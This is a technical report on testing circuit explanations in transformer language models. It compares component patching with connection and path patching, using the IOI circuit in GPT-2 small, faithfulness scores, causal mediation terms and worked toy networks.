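# Patching connections versus patching components when testing circuit explanations

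## What does a circuit explanation claim?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Their explanation is often a circuit, a small set of parts and the connections between them that they think is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. They test a proposed circuit by patching, which means running the network on one input and overwriting some of its internal values, usually with values from a run on a different input. Node patching overwrites everything a part sends out, while edge patching overwrites only what it sends to one other part. The two tests can give different results for the same circuit because of how information moves inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

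### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The vector starts as a representation of the token. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and one MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. These heads and blocks are the components, or nodes, of the circuits discussed here. Each component reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

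Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is just the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs so far. If z₁, z₂, … are the outputs of the components before some component v, then apart from a normalising step

input to v = starting vector + z₁ + z₂ + …

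Each term in this sum is a connection, or edge, from an earlier component (the sender) to v (the receiver). A head in the first layer therefore has a potential direct connection to a head in the last. But each component reads the stream through its own learned weights, which may pick up almost nothing of what a given sender wrote.

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways. It computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it might read from. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to that position, and the value is the information it moves from there. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a sender can change where a head attends by altering its queries or keys, or change what it moves by altering its values. The claim "head A feeds head B" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of B's inputs A affects.

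Even a small model has many potential connections. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts these, plus the token input and the logits, as 158 nodes. If queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, 31,320 connections lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total, 32,491. If each head has a single input instead, the total drops to 11,611. Researchers choose the level of detail, and some studies go finer, down to single neurons or to a separate node for each token position.

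### Components and the connections between them

Someone who proposes a circuit makes two claims. The first is that specific components matter for the behaviour and the rest of the model isn't needed. The second is that information passes between these components only through specific connections. Suppose components A, B and C all matter, and only C writes the answer. A might send information to B, which processes it and passes the result to C. Or A and B might each send information to C but not to each other. These two circuits have the same components but implement different algorithms.

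Published work differs in how much weight it puts on the second claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of chosen components, which keep whatever connections the model has between them. Hanna and colleagues select connections, and a component belongs to the circuit only if one selected connection runs into it and another runs out. But most of a circuit's explanatory value comes from its connections. For example, an explanation might say that one head sends another information about which name to skip, and a list of heads does not include that.

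### Clean inputs, corrupted inputs and what to put in their place

A patching experiment usually needs two prompts, a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input that has the same form but with the relevant information changed. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which should change the verb from "are" to "is".

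The choice of prompt pair determines which components a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will pick out components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

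To ablate a component or connection is to replace its value so as to remove the information in it. There are three common replacements, or ablation values:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. It is simple, but later components may rely on the average value of a sender as a kind of constant, so zeros can do damage that has nothing to do with the behaviour.
- Mean ablation puts in the average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.
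- Resample ablation puts in the value from one other input, normally the corrupted one. The value is at least one that the model really produces.

Different ablations can disagree about whether a connection belongs in a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights were compiled from a short program instead of trained. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another input, so it changes nothing the model uses and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions, which makes the connection look essential. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out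 the positions counts as part of the task.

Patching can also run in two directions. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the replaced values were necessary. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether those values are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean, while denoising A alone restores the output. Denoising a late component can restore the whole behaviour without showing which earlier components took part, because its clean value already reflects what they computed in the clean run.

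### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually score a whole circuit by noising on a large scale. They run the model on clean inputs, ablate everything outside the circuit, and measure the fraction of the behaviour that remains. This fraction is the faithfulness score.

For a prompt where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong, the behaviour can be measured as the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The score that Miller and colleagues use is

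faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

Suppose the full model gives the right answer, "Mary", a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a difference of 3.5. After the ablation, the logits are 14.9 and 12.1, a difference of 2.8. The circuit then scores 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%. The score can exceed 100%, for example when the ablation removes components that were reducing the difference, and it is negative if the ablated model gives "John" the higher logit.

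Some researchers first subtract a baseline. Hanna and colleagues compute (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on clean inputs and b′ its performance on corrupted ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has a similar formula, with the score of a fully ablated model as the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 0.5, the circuit would score 2.3 / 3.0, about 77%. Others compare the circuit's whole next-token distribution with the model's, so they don't have to name a right and a wrong answer.

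A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated, because the order of averaging and dividing can change it substantially. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that dividing first gave substantially higher percentages on a real circuit.

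### The IOI circuit

The rest of this report uses that real circuit, the best-studied one in language models, as its main example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

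A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure in the following chain.

| Sender | Receiver | Where the link enters | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Induction Heads | key, at "went" | marks "went" as the word that came after "John" |
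| Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads | S-Inhibition Heads | mainly value, at the second "John" | passes on that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Name Mover Heads | query, at the final "to" | steers attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | logits | directly | copies the name attended to, "Mary" |

The circuit detects the repeated "John" in two ways. A Duplicate Token Head at the second "John" attends directly to the first. An Induction Head attends to the word after the first "John", which it can find because a Previous Token Head has already copied information about the preceding word to that position. Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads both pass their results to the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John). Some heads also affect the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads, but their effect on the values matters more.

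The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with output from altered prompts. Reversing only the name information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position information reduced it to −0.99, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

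The chain contains 16 of the 26 heads. Two more, the Negative Name Movers, reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The other eight are Backup Name Movers, which mostly matter when the regular Name Movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues found these backups after ablating all three Name Movers at once and seeing the logit difference drop by only 5%.

### How the circuit was found and how it was scored

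Wang and colleagues found these links by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a method they introduced. Path patching replaces the signal along a chosen route from a head and leaves the head's other routes unchanged. For the corrupted input, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated. At each step they looked for heads that changed the logit difference through a given input of the heads they had already found. They let the signal pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads.

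This is good evidence for the links they tested, though they did not test every input. For the S-Inhibition Heads they tested queries, keys and values, and found that values mattered most. For the Name Movers they tested only queries. They left out the values because these seemed simply to copy names, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its keys probably held little information about the task. The "query" in the third row of the table therefore rests partly on an experiment and partly on this reasoning.

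The published circuit also specifies connections less precisely than it appears to, because it links classes of heads rather than individual heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed an explicit list of connections to compare their results with. They connected every head in a class to every head in the classes it was linked with, then added all the connections between those heads and the MLP blocks, the input and the output. This gave 1,041 connections.

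To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues went back to intervening on whole heads. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts, and did the same to the circuit's heads at token positions where they had no role in the circuit. They left all the MLP blocks intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which is a faithfulness score of 87%.

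This procedure leaves all connections between surviving heads intact, including those the explanation omits. For example, in the proposed chain, a Duplicate Token Head influences the Name Movers through the S-Inhibition Heads. But its output at the second "John" stays in the residual stream, where a Name Mover can read it directly, and the test left that direct connection intact. The 87% is therefore evidence that the right heads are on the list, but much weaker evidence that information flows between them as described. Miller and colleagues, who later rescored the circuit by its connections, note that the circuit is specified as a set of connections, but Wang and colleagues evaluated it by ablating components. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), most circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, whether or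 not those connections are part of the circuit.

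## What does each kind of patch change inside the model?

Node, edge and path patching all begin with two ordinary runs of the model, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input. The experimenter saves every component's output from both runs, then runs the model on the clean input again, replacing values at chosen places with those from the corrupted run. The methods differ in which later components receive a corrupted value and in what the model recomputes afterwards. Denoising works the same way with the two inputs swapped.

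### Patching a component

To patch a node, the experimenter lets the model run normally up to the chosen component, overwrites that component's output with its value from the corrupted run, and lets the model continue. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define this last step as computing each later component from whatever inputs it now has. Any component that takes the patched output as input receives the replacement, so its output may change, and the change can spread to the end of the model. Earlier components keep their clean values. The other heads in the same layer do too, because heads in one layer do not receive each other's outputs.

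A node patch therefore measures the net effect of every route out of the component. In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) helps by steering the Name Movers, but the two Negative Name Movers, which push against the right answer, also depend on it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) found that these two heads do only about half as much harm once head 8.6 is ablated. Patching head 8.6 weakens some heads that help and some that hurt, and the change in logit difference reflects only the net effect.

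### Patching a connection

An edge patch changes what one receiver gets from one sender. Because a component's input is a sum, the experimenter can take one term out and put another in. For a sender u and a receiver v,

new input to v = old input to v − clean output of u + corrupted output of u

When an edge patch changes what v receives from u, every other component that reads u still gets u's clean output. The model then recomputes v and everything after it. For example, if the patch runs from head 8.6 to the query of Name Mover 9.9, only that query changes at first. The Negative Name Movers still get the clean signal from head 8.6, although the patch may affect them later if they read head 9.9. After the receiver, the change spreads along every route, as it does after a node patch.

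Three details matter in practice:

- One sender can have three connections to the same head, so Li and Janson label each connection with the sender, the receiver and the input slot it fills.
- In GPT-2, each component normalises the residual stream for itself before using it. The patch goes in before this step, and the model recomputes the normalisation. Changing one sender's term can therefore slightly rescale what the receiver gets from all the others.
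- If other patches have already altered the sender, the experimenter has to subtract its current output and not its clean one. Suppose a sender's output is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and an earlier patch has lowered it to 0.5. Subtracting 2 and adding 0 would leave the receiver with −1.5 from this sender instead of 0. The implementation in *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduced a software library for these experiments, keeps a running record of current outputs for this reason.

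The size of the effect is the change in some measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as the clean run's value minus the patched run's value, so a positive number means the connection raised the measure. The examples below use the opposite sign, patched minus clean, so a negative number means the patch lowered the measure.

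### Patching all of a sender's connections

Patching every outgoing connection of a component has the same effect as patching the component itself, provided both patches use the same corrupted run. Under either patch, the first later component that reads the patched component's output gets the corrupted version of that output and otherwise clean input, so it computes the same result. The next component then also has the same input under both patches, and so on up to the logits. The patched connections have to include the component's direct connection to the logits and its connections to the query, key and value inputs of every later head.

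This makes a node patch a special case of an edge patch. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) makes the same distinction for causal models in general. It calls a set of edge interventions "node consistent" if all the chosen edges leaving the same variable carry the same value. If an edge intervention assigns conflicting values to edges leaving one variable, no intervention on the variable itself can reproduce it.

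Edge interventions can also distinguish systems that node interventions cannot. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) illustrates this with the distributive law. A system that computes x(y + z) and one that computes xy + xz give the same output for all x, y and z, so setting the three inputs can't tell them apart. But in xy + xz, x enters two products, and an experimenter can change it in just one of them to get x′y + xz. This isn't possible in x(y + z), because x is used only once.

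### A worked example

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain their method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

A = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A) + A

Here A is the residual stream after the first layer and G is the output. The component f₀ has two outgoing connections, one to f₁ and one directly to G. Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0.

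On the clean input, f₀ gives 2, A is 2 + 1 = 3, f₁ gives 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On the corrupted input, every value is 0. The patches give the following results.

| Patch | Input to f₁ | Output of f₁ | Final output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 0 |
| Node f₀ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | −10 |
| Edge from f₀ to f₁ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | −8 |
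| Edge from f₀ to output | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | −2 |

The two edge effects, −8 and −2, add up to the node effect of −10. They show that most of f₀'s contribution goes through f₁, which the node patch alone could not reveal.

The edge effects sum to the node effect here only because the network adds the contributions of the two routes out of f₀ at the output. If we instead measure behaviour by the square of the output, the clean value is 144. Patching the node gives 2² = 4, a change of −140. Patching the edge into f₁ gives 4² = 16, a change of −128, and patching the edge to the output gives 10² = 100, a change of −44. The edge effects now sum to −172, which overshoots the node effect by 32, the cross term from squaring, 2 × (−8) × (−2).

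A real model has nonlinear steps like this in many places, including the softmax that turns a head's scores into attention weights. As a result, edge scores measured separately are not shares of the node score. Patching all the node's edges in one run gives the same score as patching the node.

### Patching a route of several steps

A path patch follows a change along one whole route and keeps it off every other. Suppose the route runs from head 0.0 through an MLP block to head 1.0 and then to the logits, in a model with a second head in the later layer, head 1.1. The experimenter would

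1. compute the MLP block with head 0.0's contribution corrupted and its other inputs clean,
2. give the altered MLP output to head 1.0 alone and compute that head,
3. give head 1.0's altered output to the logits, with every other contribution clean.

An edge patch from head 0.0 to the MLP block shares only the first step of a path patch that runs from head 0.0 through the MLP block to head 1.0. With the edge patch, the altered MLP output would also reach head 1.1 and the logits.

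Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues handle routes in general by "treeifying" the network. Wherever two or more later parts use the same result, each gets its own copy of the component that produced it and everything before that component. This repeats until no two parts share anything. This leaves exactly one copy of the input for each route through the network, and the experimenter can set each copy to the clean or the corrupted value.

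In the example, f₁ and the output both use A, so A needs two copies. Each copy of A uses x twice, once through f₀ and once directly, so x needs four. Written out with a separate label for each copy, the network is

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With all four copies set to 1, this gives 12 as before. Setting one of them to 0 patches one route.

| Corrupted copy | Route | Final output | Change |
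|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x → f₀ → f₁ → output | 4 | −8 |
| x₂ | x → f₁ → output | 7 | −5 |
| x₁ | x → f₀ → output | 10 | −2 |
| x₀ | x → output | 11 | −1 |

The two routes through f₀ have the same effects as its two edges did, because f₁ sends its output only to the final sum. The four effects add up to −16, but corrupting the whole input changes the output by only −12. The routes for x₃ and x₂ meet inside f₁, which squares their sum. Patching the x₃ route alone changes the output by −8 and patching the x₂ route alone changes it by −5, but patching both together changes it by −9.

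The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In the example, a route can pass through each layer or skip it, so every extra layer doubles the count. The count grows much faster in GPT-2 small. In each layer, a route can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes over twelve layers, which is nearly 10¹⁷ even without counting queries, keys, values and token positions separately. The same model has 11,611 connections at this level of detail. Miller and colleagues left treeified tests out of their study of faithfulness scores because such tests are often intractable.

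Some hypotheses take much less computation to test than this suggests. Because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one corrupted input for all the corrupted routes, many of the copies compute the same result, which the software can calculate once. If only the route x → f₁ → output should stay clean, the expression becomes f₁(f₀(0) + 1) + f₀(0) + 0, and f₀(0) needs computing only once. By reusing results in this way, they applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

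Another reason to use a single corrupted input is to avoid creating values inside the model that it wouldn't normally produce. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. If all three get the same corrupted input, the average is a value the model could really produce. With three different corrupted inputs, the average would blend three results and might be unlike anything the later parts of the model normally receive.

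Edge patches are enough to test many route hypotheses. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, they work whenever all copies of a component would have the same input. For example, an experimenter can test the single route from head 0.0 to the logits by running the model on the corrupted input and patching clean values into every connection off the route. But edge patches in a single run cannot corrupt two routes through the same MLP block, one from head 0.0 to head 1.0 and the other from head 0.1 to head 1.1, without also letting head 0.0 influence head 1.1. Keeping the routes separate would require running the MLP block on two different inputs and sending a different result to each later head.

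### What researchers have meant by "path patching"

The original method, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, is neither an edge patch nor a patch of one complete route. It takes four forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output:

1. Run the corrupted input and save all activations.
2. Run the clean input and save all activations.
3. Run the clean input with the sending head set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute. Save the query, key or value that the receiving head would now compute.
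4. Run the clean input once more with the saved value put into the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

The third pass freezes only the other heads, so what Wang and colleagues call the direct effect of one head on another includes both the connection between them and every path through the MLP blocks in between.

The MLP blocks of layers 3 to 7 lie between head 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6. A route can pass through or skip each of these five blocks, so there are 2⁵ = 32 routes, and only the one that skips all five is the connection itself. From head 0.1, another Duplicate Token Head, there are 256. Leaving the detours open fits the study's aim, which was to explain the attention heads. But a result from this method does not establish that the receiver reads the sender's output unchanged, since an MLP block might have transformed it.

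Later writers have used the name for other interventions:

| Work | What "path patching" changes |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a head's effect on chosen receivers, directly or through MLP blocks |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | any set of complete routes from input to output |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | a component's effect on a single target component |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | one connection |

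*How To Do Patching Fast* introduced the term "edge patching" for patching a single connection, which earlier work had not explicitly named. Usage still varies, so a reader who finds "path patching" in a paper has to check whether the MLP blocks between sender and receiver were frozen or recomputed.

### The terms of causal mediation analysis

Many of these papers describe their measurements using terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through particular intermediate variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the main terms with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. To treat it, they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works.

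- The total effect is the change in recovery from giving the drug, with aspirin use free to change as it normally would.
- A controlled direct effect is the change from giving the drug while holding aspirin at a dose the experimenter has picked.
- The natural direct effect is the change from giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they take without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect is the change from withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

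The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter fixes the aspirin at a positive dose.

In the worked example, we can treat f₀'s output as the drug and f₁'s output as the aspirin. The effects of corrupting f₀, measured by the squared output, are as follows.

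| Effect of corrupting f₀ | Value of f₁'s output | Measure before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | changes from 9 to 1 | 144 → 4 | −140 |
| Natural direct | stays at its clean value, 9 | 144 → 100 | −44 |
| Natural indirect | changes from 9 to 1, while the output still gets f₀'s clean value | 144 → 16 | −128 |
| Controlled direct | held at 0 throughout | 9 → 1 | −8 |

A node patch measures the total effect of the component, and an edge patch into the output measures its natural direct effect. Zero-ablating f₁ and then patching f₀ would give the controlled direct effect, which is much smaller here.

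Pearl also shows why the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. The total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, and the direct effects of a change and its reverse cancel only in linear systems. With patches, an edge's measured effect can depend on the order of patching. Patching the edge into f₁ takes the measure from 144 to 16, and then patching the edge to the output as well takes it from 16 to 4. These changes of −128 and −12 sum to the total of −140. Patching only the edge to the output changes the measure by −44, because the edge into f₁ is still clean.

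The name of the effect that a node patch measures depends on what counts as the cause. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as the intermediate variable, so for them the patch measures a natural indirect effect, the part of the input's effect that passes through the component. The number is the same under either name, but a reader who does not know which cause the researchers mean can mistake one quantity for another.

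Vaidvanathan and colleagues also take the input as the cause, and they work out exactly how the results of noising and denoising differ. In the example with the plain, unsquared output, noising f₀ lowers the output from 12 to 2, a loss of 10. Denoising f₀, by putting its clean value of 2 into the corrupted run, raises the output from 0 to 6, a gain of 6. The difference of 4 comes from an interaction between f₀ and x. The function f₁ squares the sum of f₀'s output and x, which in the clean run gives (2 + 1)² = 4 + 1 + 4, where the last 4 appears only when both are clean. Noising f₀ removes that 4, but denoising f₀ does not restore it because x is still corrupted. Patching only the edge from f₀ to f₁ has the same problem, with an effect of 8 when noising and 4 when denoising.

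They proved that the interaction disappears if everything after the patched component is linear, apart from constants, over the range of values in the runs. In real models it can be large. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effects on the IOI task, once by noising and once by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15. For Name Mover 9.9, denoising changed the logit difference by 2.575 and noising by 0.294. Comparing a node test with an edge test is therefore fair only if both use the same direction (noising or denoising) and the same corrupted prompts.

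Multi-step path patching corresponds to Pearl's path-specific effect. Suppose X affects Z, Z affects W and W affects Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. To isolate the route X → Z → W → Y, Pearl computes W from the new Z and the old X, then Y from the new W and the old Z. Z and W cannot be held constant, because the effect has to pass through both. The three numbered steps for heads 0.0 and 1.0 follow this procedure, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their method as a deterministic version of it.

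An experimenter can run a neural network on the same prompt as many times as needed and set any internal value, so the main obstacle to estimating such effects is the compute the runs require. In medicine, such effects are often impossible to estimate because no one can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

### How much each test costs

Once the clean and corrupted activations are saved, a node patch takes one more forward pass, so testing every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 156 passes. An edge patch also takes one pass, because the experimenter can work out the receiver's new input by subtraction and addition. But the model has many more connections than components, and testing each connection takes 11,611 or 32,491 passes, depending on the level of detail. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that this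 makes ACDC, the automated search that Conmy and colleagues introduced, very slow.

After the saved passes, the method of Wang and colleagues needs two more passes for each test. The MLP blocks between the sender and receiver have to recompute before the receiver gets its new input, so subtraction alone can't give that input. Wang and colleagues also averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs, though a computer can process many pairs in one batch. For complete routes, the amount of computation depends on how many versions of each component the hypothesis requires, and testing every route separately is infeasible.

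Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed for edge tests. Nothing before the receiver changes, so the software can save the outputs of the earlier layers and restart from there. It can also patch any number of connections in the same pass. *How To Do Patching Fast* stores the corrupted and current outputs of all senders in two arrays, and a list of switches for each receiver determines which differences to add to its input. Scoring a finished circuit by its connections therefore takes one corrupted pass and one patched pass, however many connections lie outside it, which is no more than scoring it by its components takes. Searching for the connections is what requires a lot of computation, and researchers often reduce it with gradient approximations. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that these can score every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

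## When can patching components and patching connections disagree?

Patching a component has the same effect as patching all of its outgoing connections at once. Patching components and patching connections can therefore give different results only if a component has several connections that matter, or if the circuit leaves out some of the connections among its components.

### When the tests must agree

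If only one of a component's outgoing connections matters, patching that connection gives the same result as patching the component. This is guaranteed for the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, because its only outgoing connection is to the logits. For other components, the remaining connections must have no effect when patched together. Testing them one at a time isn't enough, because two connections can carry the same information, so that patching either one alone changes nothing.

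Node-level and edge-level evaluation of a whole circuit give the same score if both use the same ablation values and the circuit includes every connection among its components, counting the token input and the logits as components. Every excluded connection then has at least one end outside the circuit. Edge-level evaluation corrupts the inputs that come from outside the circuit, and node-level evaluation does the same by ablating the components that send them. Each component in the circuit therefore gets the same input in both tests.

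Most explanations, including the IOI circuit, list fewer connections than this.

The examples below use tiny networks. Components that read the prompt directly have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A negative effect means the patch lowered the output.

### The same components with different connections

In both of these networks, A and C read the prompt and the clean output is 2. In network 1, B copies A and the output is B + C. In network 2, B copies C and the output is A + B.

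| Patch | Effect in network 1 | Effect in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | −1 | −1 |
| Node B | −1 | −1 |
| Node C | −1 | −1 |
| Edge from A to B | −1 | 0 |
| Edge from A to output | 0 | −1 |
| Nodes A and B together | −1 | −2 |

Patching one component at a time cannot distinguish the two networks. Denoising cannot distinguish them either, because restoring any one component raises the output from 0 to 1 in both.

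Now suppose the model contains network 2, but a researcher describes it with the connections of network 1. The description names all three components, so node-level evaluation has nothing to ablate and gives 100%. Edge-level evaluation keeps the listed connections (A to B, B to the output, and C to the output) and corrupts the others. Network 2 uses two unlisted connections, from C to B and from A to the output, and both now carry 0. B therefore passes 0 to the output. The connections from A to B and from C to the output still carry clean values, but the network doesn't use them, so the output and the score are both 0.

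The last row of the table shows that node patches can distinguish the networks. In network 1, B only passes on what it gets from A, so patching both has no more effect than patching one. In network 2, A and B contribute separately, so patching both has a larger effect. The weakness of node tests therefore comes from patching components one at a time and, when scoring a circuit, from keeping every connection among the components that remain. Testing every pair of components takes about as many patches as testing every connection. In GPT-2 small, the 156 heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs, slightly more than the model's 11,611 connections.

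Heimersheim and Nanda give a more concrete example, an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting the starting vector for "Peace" breaks the completion, but doesn't show whether the head, the neuron, or both depend on that vector. Patching the vector's connections to the head and the neuron separately shows that only the neuron does.

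### Routes that cancel

Let A read the prompt, let B = −A, and let the output be A + B. On the clean input, A is 1, B is −1 and the output is 0. Patching node A sets both to 0, so the output stays at 0 and A appears to do nothing. Its two connections tell a different story:

- Patching the edge from A to the output gives 0 − 1 = −1, an effect of −1.
- Patching the edge from A to B gives 1 + 0 = 1, an effect of +1.

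Partial cancellation can push a circuit's score far above 100% or below 0%. If B = −0.5A, the clean output is 0.5. Suppose a circuit includes both components but omits the connection from A to B. Edge-level evaluation keeps A's contribution of 1 and removes B's contribution of −0.5, so the circuit scores 1 / 0.5 = 200%. If the circuit instead omits the connection from A to the output, it scores −0.5 / 0.5 = −100%. Node-level evaluation gives 100% in both cases because it keeps both components and all their connections.

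Strong cancellation does occur in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examined important neurons that a fast gradient approximation to node patching had missed in Pythia-12B, the largest of a family of open language models. They used a pair of prompts that ask for the country of Barcelona or of Beijing. For each neuron, they divided the size of its direct effect on the output by the size of its total effect, which node patching measures. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, but two of the three worst misses had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. At a ratio of 12.2, the total effect is only about 8% as large as the direct effect, because the neuron's other routes offset nearly all of it.

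Kramár and colleagues picked these neurons because the approximation had failed on them, so the neurons are extreme cases. They also found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so correcting for it helped less when they averaged over many pairs. They point out that someone scoring connections can find cancelling routes by looking at the edges out of the node.

### Important components joined by an unimportant connection

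Suppose components A and B both read the prompt and the output is A + B. B comes after A, so a connection from A to B is possible, but B's weights are such that A's output has no effect on B. Patching either component lowers the output by 1, but patching the connection between them has no effect.

Someone who finds the important components and then draws a connection between every pair will include this edge. Conmy and colleagues used a similar approach when they compared search methods. Two of the methods scored components, but the target circuits were sets of connections, so they included every edge between two components that scored highly enough. Miller and colleagues note that this procedure may be unable to rank the edges correctly, since two components can each be important when the edge between them is not.

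A faithfulness score will not reveal this mistake. The circuit scores 100% in edge-level evaluation with or without the edge from A to B, because keeping an edge clean does not lower the score if the edge carries nothing useful. To find the mistake, a researcher has to patch the edge itself. Useless edges can make up most of a diagram. Ten components in a chain need only nine connections, but they form 45 pairs, so connecting every pair would add 36 connections that do nothing.

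### Mediation and calibration

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that they say look identical when researchers patch components. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens its signal. They say path patching distinguishes the two because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

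In one example where even the sizes of the effects match, B copies A in both networks. The output is B in the mediation network and A × B in the amplification network, where B controls how much of A's signal reaches the output.

| Patch | Mediation, output = B | Amplification, output = A × B |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | −1 | −1 |
| Node B | −1 | −1 |
| Nodes A and B together | −1 | −1 |
| Edge from A to B | −1 | −1 |
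| Edge from A to output | 0 | −1 |

In this network, unlike in networks 1 and 2, patching both nodes with corrupted values does not help. An experimenter could corrupt A while holding B at its clean value, but here that is the same as patching the edge from A to the output. If a researcher mistook the amplification network for mediation and listed only the route from A through B to the output, the circuit would score 100% under node patching and 0% under edge patching.

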